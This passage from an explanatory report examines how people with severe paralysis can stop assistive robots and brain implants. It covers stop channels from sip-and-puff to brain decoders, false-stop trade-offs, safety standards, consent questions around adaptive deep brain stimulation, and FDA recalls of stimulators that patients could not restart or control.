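To use a sip-and-puff switch, a person must be able to close their lips around a tube, and their mouth must be free. The feeding study found the same problem with voice control and mouth joysticks, which people couldn't use while talking or chewing. Someone who starts coughing as the fork approaches could be unable to use a mouth-operated stop when they need it.

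Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and does not speak, steered a mobile robot with his head for a week at home. Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues (*Independence in the Home*, 2023) put a motion sensor on a chin strap, which Evans had suggested because it would stay in place during spasms. The robot stopped when his head was held within 10 degrees of the head's starting position. He could also move his left thumb enough to click a computer mouse, and a pattern of clicks put the robot into an idle mode in which head movements had no effect.

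Evans needed both controls. The robot sometimes moved when he had a spasm or looked around the room. The sensor also drifted, particularly when his legs shook in the wheelchair, so the software's "straight ahead" position became inaccurate. Evans couldn't detect the drift until the robot moved unexpectedly, and by then straightening his head might not have stopped it. The thumb click didn't depend on the head sensor. By the fourth day Evans had learned to switch to idle and reset the sensor himself, so from then on no researcher had to reset the robot or the objects around it.

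A gaze command is quick, but as Harrell's case shows, one tracker fault can disable every gaze control at once. Anyone who steers a robot by gaze also has to look away from the robot to select an on-screen stop button.

### Voice, muscle and brain signals

Voice works well as a stop command for a robot that the user steers in some other way. But in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, one laptop processes both the spoken commands and the muscle signals that control the home robot, so a laptop crash could disable both.

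Muscle signals can be fast even in a paralysed arm. The home robot's software took 240 to 440 milliseconds to accept a gesture from sensor sleeves on the user's forearms. But the sleeves slipped and the contact between skin and electrodes changed, so the researchers retrained the software about twice a day. After a night without sleep, the user appeared to miss several prompts to make a gesture, and he might miss a real danger in the same way.

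Someone whose muscles have failed may have only brain signals left to give a command. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control for an Individual* (Luo, Angrick and colleagues, 2023) tested six spoken commands, such as "up", "enter" and "back", with a man who had ALS and an implant on the surface of his brain. The system responded a median of 1.24 seconds after he finished a word. It made 0.19 false detections a minute while he practised on an on-screen board, and 0.71 a minute while he controlled a lamp, a radio and a television. At the second rate, a brain-signal stop switch would halt a robot by mistake about 43 times an hour.

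That hourly figure is rough, because the practice sessions lasted only about five minutes each and there were nine sessions with household devices. The system also misread about one command in seven during device control, so it might have read "stop" as "left". The man could still speak, though not clearly, so the same method could do worse for someone who can't move their mouth at all.

| Stop channel | Time for a command to register | Typical failure | Does it survive a fault in the system? |
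|---|---|---|---|
| Button | Up to about 0.5 s in the feeding robot | Out of reach | Yes, if it cuts the motors directly or the arm halts without an "all clear" |
| Sip-and-puff | Not measured by Nejati Javaremi and Argall | Chewing, coughing, weak lips | Yes, unless the user also steers with it |
| Head position | As long as it takes to straighten the head | Spasm, looking around, sensor drift | Not if the same sensor steers the robot |
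| Gaze | 0.5–1 s for Harrell | Tracker loses the eyes | Not if the user also steers by gaze |
| Voice | Time to say and recognise the command | Noise, chewing, weak voice | Partly, if it shares a computer |
| Residual muscle signals | 0.24–0.44 s | Shifted sensors, tiredness | Not if the same sensors steer the robot |
| Brain signals | 1.24 s after the end of a word | False and missed detections | Not if the same decoder steers the robot |

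An arm moving at 10 cm a second travels 2 to 4 cm in the time the muscle sensors need to register a stop command, and more than 12 cm in the time the brain decoder needs. The user also has to notice the danger first. Kronhardt, Pascher and Gerken knew of no study comparing types of warning for assistive robots, so in *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2023) they drew on driving-simulator research. Drivers took over from an automated car faster after a sound or vibration than after a visual warning, and combining types of warning generally worked best. A sound before the arm moves might help a user who is watching television, though the drivers in these studies were able to grab a steering wheel.

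The user also needs feedback that the command has registered. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports that several people testing another feeding robot tapped the touchscreen repeatedly because the buttons didn't show that the first tap had registered. If one button both stops and restarts a robot, a second tap could set it moving again.

### Controls that halt when the signal ceases

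An enabling control lets the machine move only while the user keeps sending a signal. The machine halts when the signal stops, so nobody has to press a stop button. Evans's head control worked this way, since the robot moved only while he tilted or turned his head.

The robot with the muscle sensors used the same principle to travel between rooms. Its software planned a route to the kitchen but followed it only while the user held the "forward" gesture. A "backward" gesture overrode the route. If he turned one way and the software turned the other, the robot followed his command, and no arbitration weight could override it. The software treated uncertain gestures as rest, so a fading signal would tend to stop the robot.

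Fatigue and spasm affect the two designs differently:

| Problem | Stop that needs a signal | Enabling control |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | The user can't send the command, so the machine keeps going | The machine halts, perhaps halfway through a task |
| Spasm | The user may stop the machine by accident or be unable to reach the switch | The spasm may supply the signal, so the machine keeps moving |
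| Sensor falls off | The machine keeps going unless software notices the fault | The machine halts if the software treats a lost signal as rest |

A three-position switch used with industrial robots is a partial answer to the problem of spasm. A worker near a moving robot may hold the switch, and the robot moves only while the worker squeezes it lightly. Letting go or clenching stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either. An assistive robot could likewise treat an unusually strong or sudden signal as a stop. Padmanabha and colleagues suggest something similar for Evans, whose steering movements are slow. Software would recognise fast head movements and switch the robot to idle.

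Holding a signal is tiring, so enabling controls suit short movements better than long ones. They don't suit a brain stimulator or a communication implant, because nobody can hold a signal all day and night to keep their treatment or their voice. A robot user may do best with an enabling control for ordinary movement and a separate stop in case that control sticks.

### How many false stops are too many?

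Suppose software checks once a second whether the user wants to stop, and wrongly detects a stop command in 0.1% of checks. With 3,600 checks an hour, the user would get 3.6 false stops an hour on average, which would be very frustrating during a meal.

The software could wait for three detections in a row before stopping the device. If the errors are independent, the chance of three false detections in a row is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion, which is about one false stop in 32 years of continuous use. But a real stop would take two seconds longer, and an arm moving at 10 cm a second would travel another 20 cm in that time.

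The rule also makes real commands easier to miss. If the software detects a genuine attempt 95% of the time at each decision, it will detect it three times in a row only 86% of the time. Requiring two detections in the last three decisions would be a better compromise. It would catch 99% of attempts within three decisions, usually add only one second of delay, and produce one false stop in about 140 hours.

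All of this assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they tend to come in bursts. A spasm may last several seconds, and the Utrecht woman's daytime decoder produced false clicks hour after hour while she slept. If each error had an even chance of continuing into the next decision, a quarter of the 3.6 hourly errors would last for at least three decisions, and the user would get 0.9 false stops an hour instead of almost none.

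In the muscle-sensor trial, the software read each arm 25 times a second and required six of 11 consecutive readings to agree. This voting cut the left arm's average false-positive rate from 4.2% to 0.3%. If errors had been independent, the rate would have fallen to about 0.0002%, more than a thousand times lower. Some of the gap comes from averaging good and bad days together, but neighbouring readings also shared half their data, so the same twitch could spoil several of them. Voting and smoothing together cut the rate from 4.2% to 0.1% for the left arm and from 8.3% to 0.5% for the right.

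A designer can require more evidence to start a machine than to stop it. The man in the study by Luo and colleagues had to say "enter" three times in a row to activate the controls, which is a reasonable delay for turning on a lamp. When a robotic arm is near someone's face, a faster stop may justify a few extra false stops.

Users could also set this balance themselves. *WAFFLE* (2025) describes a system that uses wearable sensors to predict when a person is ready for a bite. The user chooses the threshold that determines when the robot should proceed or stop. Two people with motor impairments tried the system. A person's best setting may change during the day. In *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025), people who need help with eating said that how they would want to control a feeding robot depends on their energy level and, over time, on their condition. One user chose a long,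 continuous mouth opening as a gesture because talking would trigger a standard open-mouth gesture.

### Who held the emergency stop at home?

In the 12-day trial with the muscle sensors, the emergency stop was a button on the robot's head that a researcher or caregiver could press, and a researcher stayed nearby to do so. The user could not move his hands and had to rely on gestures and his voice. In some tasks he sent the robot from his bedroom along a hallway to the kitchen, which put the button out of reach of anyone at his bedside.

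The motors also stopped automatically when they met too much resistance. The arm once touched the user's torso after a steering error but did not injure him.

The feeding robot gave the user more control. Researchers placed the button near him before each of ten meals at his home over five days. He could also use his mouth joystick to pause the arm from a web page, then send it back, choose another action or steer it directly. But a researcher watched the software throughout. An occupational therapist judged that the robot had raised his independence at meals from "dependent" to "supervision", which means a caregiver is still on standby.

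He couldn't eat while working during the trial, but thought he could have if the researchers had not been there. He would have taken a bite, worked for half an hour and taken another, without feeling guilty about keeping anyone waiting.

Other disabled people want the same thing. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews and observations in the homes of people who might use a robotic arm. These potential users wanted time alone, without a caregiver's help. They also wanted to be in control at all times and were wary of what a fully autonomous robot might do when it failed. Most could operate only one or two directions of movement.

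These wishes are hard to reconcile with an emergency stop that somebody else has to press. A person alone with a robot needs a stop command they can give themselves, and the robot needs automatic limits on force and speed in case they can't. None of these trials tested that arrangement with nobody else at hand, so their safety records provide little evidence about what would happen to a user on their own.

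### What safety standards assume

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires a stop that is always available, takes a single human action and overrides every other function. Suitable devices include buttons pressed with the palm, pull cords, bars and foot pedals. The machine then loses power to its moving parts, either at once or after a controlled halt. Someone must reset the device by hand where it was operated, and the reset alone must not restart the machine.

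These rules assume a person who can see the danger, reach the device, strike it and release it afterwards, and who can usually walk away from a machine that has stopped. Striking the device takes one movement, whereas a brain-signal switch can need three detections, and a night-time call in Utrecht took a minute and a half.

ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, covers household robots, wearable movement aids and robots that carry people. It refers to ISO 13850 for emergency stops, and its 2014 edition excludes robots that are medical devices. Jenamani and colleagues compared nine feeding systems and found that the developers of four, including their own, reported following ISO 13482. A developer's report of compliance can't show whether a particular user can press the emergency stop button. Developers are legally required to follow a standard only if the law says so.

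Under the rule about resetting, a user who triggers a stop by accident and can't release it may have to sit with a fork in front of their face until somebody comes. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues listed eight feeding systems. All of them let the user stop the robot, but two research systems gave the user no way to restart it. People may hesitate to use a stop if they have to call for help every time.

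A safe state therefore has to cover more than the arm's grip. The arm should stop pushing and leave the user room to breathe, speak and turn their head, while the screen, voice output and call button stay on. The user should also be able to restart the robot, after a deliberate check, with the same ability they used to stop it.

### When a stop channel fades

The woman in the Utrecht trial first used her implant at home as a backup for her eye tracker. Seven months after the surgery she began using it outdoors, where the eye tracker didn't work well enough. About two years later the disease had weakened her eye movements, and she began relying on the implant indoors too. By autumn 2019 she had stopped using the eye tracker. For 11 months after the night mode began in September 2020, she used the implant for 20 to 24 hours a day, mainly to call her caregiver. The caregiver then asked yes-or-no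 questions, which she answered by moving the corner of her mouth.

She had about two years to practise with the new channel before the old one failed, which is a strong argument for starting early. Vansteensel and colleagues report that the new channel later failed as well. Almost six years after the surgery, her clicks became less accurate and she used the system less. In December 2021 the researchers added signals from a second pair of electrodes to try to keep it reliable. In the months after she stopped using the implant, she also lost the movement at the corner of her mouth, which was her last voluntary movement.

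The equipment still appeared to be working, because the electrodes recorded a strong response when researchers brushed her hand, even as the signal from her attempted hand movements faded almost to nothing. Scans showed that brain tissue in the hemisphere without the implant had shrunk from 85% to 72% of the measured volume, a much larger loss than healthy ageing causes. The researchers think the disease was the likely cause, though waning attention or cognitive decline may have contributed.

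An automatic check of the electrodes would probably have reported no fault. A useful test of a stop channel has to have the person give the command at the times they depend on it, and count both missed and false commands. It has to be repeated as the disease progresses, often enough to leave time to set up a replacement. At the woman's request, the home logs left out her messages and the accuracy of her clicks, so the researchers measured accuracy during their visits. A short test that she agreed to, separate from her conversations, could have protected her privacy and still given an earlier warning between visits.

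The case also shows the danger of using one channel for the stop command, speech and calls for help. Harrell's horn has the same weakness. If a person has a second usable signal, even a slight thumb movement like Evans's, it should operate a call button with its own battery.

She had no second signal that could summon anyone. For a person in that position, the implant's computer could regularly send an "all clear" message, like the feeding robot's, to a separate bedside alarm that would sound if the messages stopped. A flat battery, a crash or a deliberate shutdown would then bring someone to the bed. The alarm could not detect that the person had lost the ability to call while the computer was still running, so a caregiver would also have to check on them at set times.

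## What if stimulation changes the judgement of the person deciding?

Every stop channel described so far depends on the user's judgement about when to stop. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) can alter that judgement. Some people with Parkinson's disease become manic on the same stimulation that lets them move, and a manic person may see no reason to turn it down.

### Who sets the stimulation?

After the surgery, a clinician chooses which electrode contacts deliver the pulses and how strong the pulses are. Stronger stimulation generally gives more relief from stiffness, slowness and tremor, until side effects such as tingling or slurred speech outweigh the benefit. Finding a good setting takes repeated adjustments, and clinicians can now make some of them remotely. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) includes a summary from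 the manufacturer Abbott of a randomised trial of its remote system. Patients whose clinicians used it improved about 15 days sooner than those who had to visit a clinic.

Patients with deep brain stimulation (DBS) usually have a handheld controller that turns the stimulation on and off, and some can also adjust its strength within a range the clinician has allowed. In their Dutch article on the ethics of DBS, *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) point out that this is less control than people have over a drug. Someone on tablets can cut the dose immediately, even against medical advice, but a DBS patient depends largely on the doctor to change the settings.

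The off switch is a poor substitute for that freedom because using it makes symptoms so much worse. HealthDay's *Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation Effective Long Term for Parkinson Disease* (2025) gives results for 137 people who completed five years of treatment. Without medication, their average score for movement problems (higher is worse) fell from 42.8 to 21.1 after one year and was 27.6 after five. Turning the stimulator off at that point would probably raise the average above the original 42.8, because the disease will have advanced.

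### Stimulation that adjusts itself

Adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes the strength of its pulses without the patient approving each change. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) explains how clinicians set it up in the ADAPT-PD trial. The stimulator, Medtronic's Percept, measures a brain rhythm of 8 to 30 cycles a second that tends to strengthen as a dose of medication wears off.

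The clinician first finds an upper and a lower limit for stimulation, and the software can't go outside them. The upper limit is the strongest safe stimulation that controls symptoms when the patient is off medication, and the lower limit is the weakest that controls them when the patient is on it. Some earlier systems could reduce stimulation to zero, and in at least one study this occasionally brought symptoms back.

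The clinician then records the rhythm for 30 seconds at each stimulation limit. In "dual threshold" mode, the average strengths of the rhythm in the two recordings become the thresholds. Stimulation rises when the rhythm is stronger than the upper threshold, falls when it is weaker than the lower one and otherwise stays the same. In "single threshold" mode, the stimulator switches between the two limits whenever the rhythm crosses a single threshold, and a crossing on one side of the brain can change the stimulation on both sides.

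Suppose the limits are 2 and 3 milliamps (invented figures). By default, the dual mode takes two and a half minutes to raise the current from 2 to 3 and five minutes to lower it again. The single mode makes the same change in a quarter of a second, so the patient couldn't approve each change.

| | Constant DBS | Adaptive, dual threshold | Adaptive, single threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what changes the strength | Clinician, or patient within an allowed range | Software, within the clinician's limits | Software, within the clinician's limits |
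| Default time for a full change | Until someone adjusts it | 2.5 minutes up, 5 minutes down | 0.25 seconds |
| What the patient could do in ADAPT-PD | Not applicable | Pause and return to constant DBS | Pause and return to constant DBS |

Participants in ADAPT-PD could return to constant stimulation at any time. The researchers told them to pause the adaptive mode if they felt it wasn't working well, and then to notify the clinician. Pausing restored their previous constant settings, so they could stop the automation without losing the treatment.

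### What the adaptive trial found

ADAPT-PD enrolled 68 people in the United States, Canada and Europe who were already doing well on constant DBS. Those who tolerated both adaptive modes spent 30 days on each, in random order and without knowing which was which. Those who tolerated only one mode used only that one. Afterwards, participants could stay on adaptive DBS for another ten months.

The main measure was how many hours a day participants had their symptoms under control without troublesome involuntary movements, as recorded in their diaries. Participants met the goal if they lost less than two of these hours a day compared with constant DBS. According to *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), 91% met it in the dual mode (40 people evaluated) and 79% in the single mode (35 evaluated). The single mode used 15% less electrical energy than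 constant DBS. All but one of the side effects from stimulation resolved while clinicians were setting up and adjusting the system.

These results are less impressive than they look. The researchers chose the two-hour threshold after the fact, and someone who lost an hour and a half of good movement every day would still count as a success. Medtronic, which makes the stimulator, sponsored the trial. A review, *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, adds that about a third of those enrolled never reached the analysis, because they couldn't tolerate adaptive DBS or their brain signals weren't good enough. Of the remaining 45, 43 chose to stay on adaptive DBS, which is 96% of those evaluated but only 63% of those enrolled. Participants who went back to constant DBS left the study, so their later experience is missing from it.

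Adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease is now on the market. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, six of eight patients on the commercial version chose to keep it after a two-week trial, though they knew which mode they were using. Interference in the recorded signal made the software adapt wrongly in some cases.

A patient can pause adaptive DBS only after noticing that something is wrong. A return of stiffness is hard to miss, but the patient may experience a change in mood as feeling well. A movement diary wouldn't reveal the mood change either, since a manic person may move very well.

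### A man who had to choose between two states

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease. He had electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that DBS commonly targets. Three years after the operation, he entered hospital in a manic state caused by the stimulation. He was behaving chaotically, had grandiose ideas and had run up serious debts. A mood stabiliser didn't help, and his doctors considered him mentally incompetent.

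When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood, insight and judgement returned to normal, but his movement symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed. They looked for a setting that would let him both move and think clearly, but there wasn't one. Leentjens and colleagues (2017) explain that the range of settings that allowed both had narrowed as his disease progressed. Limits that a clinician sets in the first weeks can therefore stop protecting a patient's judgement years later.

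Two options remained. He could live in a nursing home, bedridden but mentally well, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and carry out daily activities. After an ethical evaluation, the doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, when they considered him competent to decide about his treatment. He chose the stimulation and the ward, and entered the regional psychiatric hospital under a legal commitment, in line with his wishes.

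This case involves one man and is more than twenty years old. Lellis, Herbas and da Silva (2024), in *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, reviewed 11 studies and found that depression was the most frequent psychiatric problem after this kind of DBS, while two studies reported mania on its own. These are counts of studies, so they can't show how many patients are affected. Depression can distort a decision in the opposite direction from mania, for example by leading someone to give up a treatment that is helping.

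### Should the competent state decide?

The argument for asking the Dutch man while he was off stimulation is that a patient's agreement authorises treatment only if the patient has decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate that particular decision. He had this capacity only off stimulation, so only the choice he made in that state could count as consent. He had also lived in both states, so he knew something about what each would be like.

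*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) contrasts two philosophers' readings of his decision. Walter Glannon sees a paradox about autonomy, in which the man autonomously gave up his capacity to make later decisions about the same treatment. Felicitas Kraemer suggests that he may have chosen stimulation because he felt like himself in the manic state and experienced his life without stimulation as alien. Richter calls this speculative because it rests on Kraemer's interpretation and not on anything the patient said.

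Kraemer's suggestion still points to a real objection, which is that the unstimulated man was not a neutral judge. He was lying in bed with severe symptoms, which may have made any alternative look attractive, and he was choosing a life that the stimulated man would have to live. Letting him decide could look like declaring the unstimulated version of him the real one. Lavazza (2018), in *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity*, draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to warn that once somebody ranks a person's "true" self, or the "right" pattern of brain activity, above the others, almost any interference becomes permissible in its name.

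But doctors testing capacity only need to establish whether the person can understand and weigh this decision now. They don't have to identify the true self. If the Dutch man had been cheerful, rude and extravagant on stimulation but still able to weigh the consequences, he would have passed the test in both states, and his doctors would have had no reason to prefer the quieter one. Leentjens and colleagues argue similarly that a change in identity after DBS isn't necessarily bad, since people also revise their sense of who they are after a divorce or the death of a partner. They think the ethical question is whether the patient experiences the change as disruptive or liberating.

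While competent, the Dutch man chose the treatment that would make him incompetent. His choice counts against the suspicion that people deciding while competent will always choose to remain so.

After that choice, he could make a competent decision to leave the ward only if somebody turned the stimulation down first. In the nursing home, he would have remained competent and could have changed his mind on any day. Doctors therefore have good reason to agree on review dates with a patient like him before turning the stimulation back up. Each review would leave him immobile for a time, and stopping stimulation carries its own medical risk, so the reviews couldn't be very frequent.

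### Instructions that bind a later self

Psychiatry already has self-binding directives, or Ulysses contracts, for people who expect to lose their judgement. Such a directive instructs others to override the person's own objections later. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* describes an agreement, signed by the patient and a member of the treatment team, to involuntary admission or treatment in a future crisis. The patient can't revoke it during that crisis. Dutch law explicitly provides for these directives. German law makes ordinary advance directives binding but has no explicit provision for self-binding ones.

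A DBS patient could write something similar before the stimulator is turned on. It might direct the clinician to reduce the stimulation, even over the patient's objections, if he starts spending recklessly and a psychiatrist finds that he can't weigh the consequences. It would also need to cover the controller, since a manic patient who could adjust the strength might turn it back up.

The hard part is deciding when the instruction applies. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* says the main concern is ensuring that the person's capacity is definitely impaired when clinicians act on a directive early in an episode. A competent refusal is normally binding, but *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that these contracts usually apply despite the patient's resistance, when the patient is most likely still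 legally competent.

*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* proposes a version that avoids this by enforcing the directive only if an assessment at the time finds that the person lacks capacity. The directive helps the assessor by recording, for instance, how the person thinks and behaves when becoming ill. This version seems better for DBS.

When a patient refuses to have the stimulation turned down, clinicians need grounds to doubt the patient's capacity before they turn it down and ask again. Otherwise the assessment itself overrides the refusal. Clinicians might be tempted to settle any doubt this way because stimulation, unlike bipolar disorder, can be turned down.

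Richter accepts advance provisions for an untreatable manic state but not for a change of personality alone. He argues that removing the device because of a personality change would be too intrusive, even if the patient had asked for it beforehand. A patient who becomes harsher or more reckless but still understands the decision should be able to withdraw the earlier instruction.

The Dutch man's decision differs from an ordinary Ulysses contract because he agreed in advance to a treatment that would take away his judgement for as long as it continued. Ulysses gets his judgement back once the ship has passed the Sirens, and a psychiatric patient who accepts treatment in advance expects it to restore theirs.

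### Mood devices and tremor devices

Researchers who work on adaptive DBS disagree about how much control patients should have. For *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (2020), Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers who worked on conditions from Parkinson's disease and tremor to depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Of these, 57% raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over stimulation. More raised data privacy (91%), safety (83%) and informed consent (74%). These percentages count everyone who mentioned a subject, including those who thought the problem was small. One researcher said that patients trust the team and don't feel their agency is in question. Another thought that being able to switch from adaptive to conventional stimulation largely dealt with the concern.

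One researcher expected automatic control to trouble psychiatric patients more, and imagined how a patient might put it: "A tremor doesn't represent me. It's a dysfunction." Mood, anxiety and energy are closer to a person's sense of self. Doctors can also see a tremor stop, but they have no equally clear sign of a healthy mood. A researcher worried that a device might treat a patient's happiness at a family wedding as the start of mania and bring the depression back. Richter discusses the reverse case, in which a device for depression can't detect that its user is at a funeral and has good reason to be sad.

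The same distinction affected how much control researchers would give patients. Some would let people with tremor adjust their own stimulation fairly freely. They were wary of allowing this in OCD, because the electrodes may stimulate part of the brain's reward system and patients might overuse the stimulation. They thought it wiser to let these patients turn the device on or off but not change how strong the stimulation is.

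The Dutch patient's stimulator was treating a movement disorder, but it also changed his mood and judgement, so the diagnosis alone is a poor guide to this risk. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* proposes assessing the ethics of DBS separately for each condition and each target in the brain. That approach would have flagged his electrodes as well as those of a patient with OCD.

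Another suggestion was that the device warn the patient before turning itself down, so that the patient can refuse. This could work in the dual-threshold mode, where a change takes minutes, but not in the single-threshold mode, and frequent alerts would soon become a nuisance. One interviewee wanted doctors to have a button for turning stimulation down remotely in an emergency, but saw that this would let a doctor control the patient from a distance, and worried that someone might steal that control. Another wanted clinicians to need the patient's permission every time. That would fail in the Dutch man's situation, because a manic patient might refuse and couldn't give valid permission anyway.

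All 23 interviewees were professionals, and one worked on DBS that wasn't adaptive. Patients may have different views. Muñoz and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which most patients with conventional DBS said they would prefer their clinicians to have main control of the settings, even if patient control became available.

### Does this apply to devices that only record?

A speech decoder like Harrell's sends no current into the brain, so the reason for doubting the Dutch man's judgement, mania caused by stimulation, doesn't apply to him. Having an implant is not evidence that a person lacks capacity.

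Adaptive DBS both records and stimulates, as do some BCIs for controlling a robotic arm, which stimulate the brain to give the user a sense of touch. For these devices, the concern should depend on which part of the brain they stimulate and what effect that has. Stimulation that produces a feeling in the fingertips gives much less reason to question someone's judgement than stimulation with a known risk of mania.

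Recording can still harm people. Under Lavazza's definition, reading someone's brain data without consent violates their mental integrity, just as altering the data does. A decoder may also influence its user indirectly, such as by suggesting a sentence that the user then accepts. But a persuasive friend or a leading question can also influence people, and doctors don't normally treat someone as incapable of deciding because somebody suggested an answer.

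A doctor who doubts a decoder user's capacity needs another basis for the doubt, such as delirium, heavy sedation or a disease that has begun to affect thinking. Fading signals like those of the Utrecht participant aren't enough on their own. If the doctor is instead unsure whether the words are the user's own, that is a reason to test the decoder.

The Dutch doctors could resolve their doubt by changing the stimulation and listening to what the man said. Turning off Harrell's decoder wouldn't improve his judgement and would make his answers much slower. A person with no other way to communicate couldn't answer at all without the decoder, so anyone assessing their capacity has to leave it on.

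## What do recalls and security flaws show about remote switches?

A person with sound judgement and a reliable way to give commands can still lose control of a device if its switch is faulty. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes recalls for such faults, and several recent ones concern brain stimulators and wheelchairs that users could not stop or could not restart.

### What "recall" means for an implant

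The FDA uses "recall" for both removals and corrections. Removing an implant would mean surgery, but in a correction, people keep the device, and the company repairs it, updates its software or changes the instructions. A Class I recall is the most serious type, for devices that may cause serious injury or death. The class depends on how bad the harm could be rather than on the remedy, so a Class I recall may involve only a letter to doctors.

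Even a recall that removes devices may leave implanted ones in place. Becker's Spine Review's *Boston Scientific removes spinal cord stimulator leads after 1,000 patient injuries* describes a June 2026 Class I recall of the wires that carry current to the spine. Boston Scientific had reports of 1,081 serious injuries, but it removed only unused wires.

### The stimulators that stayed off after a scan

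Abbott makes Infinity stimulators for the brain and Proclaim stimulators for the spinal cord and nerve roots. Before an MRI scan, the patient uses a controller to put the implant into "MRI mode", which turns stimulation off to protect the patient and the device. The controller is an iPhone or iPod that runs Abbott's app and connects to the implant by Bluetooth. After the scan, the same controller ends MRI mode and stimulation resumes.

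In July 2023 Abbott began a recall because some patients could not take their implants out of MRI mode. According to the FDA's *Abbott Medical Recalls Proclaim and Infinity IPGs*, the controller could lose its connection to the implant if the phone's operating system updated during the scan period, if the app was updated or deleted, or if the implant was removed from the phone's list of Bluetooth devices. Abbott's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2023), a letter to doctors, also lists a lost or damaged phone and a forgotten Apple password.

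A clinician's programmer could end MRI mode only if it had paired with that implant earlier and still had the connection. Otherwise the patient needed surgery to replace a stimulator in working order. The recall covered 155,028 devices in the United States, and the FDA lists 186 reported incidents, 73 reported injuries and no deaths.

Most of the people affected did not have brain implants. Abbott's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2023) reports 131 permanent losses of therapy worldwide between August 2015 and August 2023 among people with spinal cord or nerve-root stimulators. Of these, 75 had led to replacement surgery. Only two people with deep brain stimulation (DBS) permanently lost therapy, and both had the surgery. But for someone with Parkinson's disease, losing stimulation can be a medical emergency, and the FDA warns that these patients also face higher risks from every operation.

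Abbott put the worldwide rate of the problem at 0.06%. That figure appears to count all implants, including those of people who never had a scan, so the risk for a patient who used MRI mode would have been higher.

The off switch had worked as intended, but neither these patients nor anyone near them could turn the implant back on. Pairing normally prevents a stranger's phone from controlling the implant. Here it also blocked every phone and programmer that might have helped.

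The recall did not fix this at first. Fierce Biotech reported that the recall clarified the instructions and did not require patients to return their devices. Doctors were to tell patients to turn off automatic updates, look after the phone and, for DBS, enter MRI mode no more than 24 hours before the scan, so a patient's treatment depended on how well they managed a phone.

Two years later, Abbott's *Update to Medical Device Correction* (2025) announced a handheld tool that wirelessly ends MRI mode on older implants so that a new controller can connect. Newer implants can pair with a new controller while still in MRI mode. Both remedies let patients regain control of their implants, but they also let a device the implant has never paired with get a response from it. Abbott therefore has to control who gets the tool and who can pair a new controller. A timer that ended MRI mode after a day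 or so would have made an outside device unnecessary, though it would have to allow for delayed scans.

### A stimulator that switched itself off every 50 days

In January 2024 Abbott (2024) announced US approval of Liberta RC, a rechargeable DBS system that clinicians can program remotely. By 20 May, 13 patients had complained of unexpectedly losing stimulation. The system turned itself off about 50 days after activation and would do so again every 50 days. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Liberta RC, Implantable Pulse Generator* (2024) covers 302 devices and lists software design as the cause. A 32-bit millisecond counter reaches its limit after 49.7 days, which is a well-known source of bugs, but neither Abbott nor the FDA has confirmed that this caused the shutdowns.

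For all 13 patients, either their own controller or a clinician's restored stimulation immediately. Abbott's *Urgent Medical Device Recall* (2024) told patients to keep the controller within reach and offered to work out the date of the next interruption. A representative could also switch on a sleep schedule, which would restart stimulation within 24 hours even if the patient did nothing. These stimulators were much less reliable than those in the MRI-mode recall, but patients had a working way to turn them back on.

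Patients need a steady enough hand to use a remote switch. Boston Scientific advises against implanting its deep brain stimulation system in anyone who can't properly operate the remote control, app or charger. That rule makes sense when a patient may have to restart the device, but someone who can operate the controls at 60 may no longer be able to at 70. Stimulation may also stop when the patient is alone, and the returning stiffness or tremor could make it hard to tap a phone. It is sensible to have a care partner who knows how to use the controller.

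In August 2024 Abbott offered a software update to fix unwanted stops in stimulation. Clinics could install it wirelessly in about 15 minutes, with stimulation off for around five of them. Patients who came without their controller couldn't use it afterwards until somebody had updated its app as well, so they might be unable to restart stimulation if it stopped again.

### When no controller can reach the implant

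A stimulator can also become impossible to turn off. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Percept PC BrainSense Implantable Neurostimulator (INS)* (2022) describes a Medtronic implant that could not communicate with the clinician's or the patient's programmer. If that happened after implantation, they might be unable to adjust the stimulation or turn it off. The recall covered a single device, so it isn't evidence that the problem was common. But the Percept also delivers adaptive DBS, which a patient can't pause if the implant no longer receives commands.

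A larger recall followed in October 2025. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Abbott Liberta* (2025) covers 722 DBS stimulators that might lose contact with the patient's controller, the clinician's or both. Abbott collected the unimplanted devices. For implanted devices, it suggested moving the controller closer to the implant and away from household appliances and Wi-Fi routers, and calling technical support if that didn't help.

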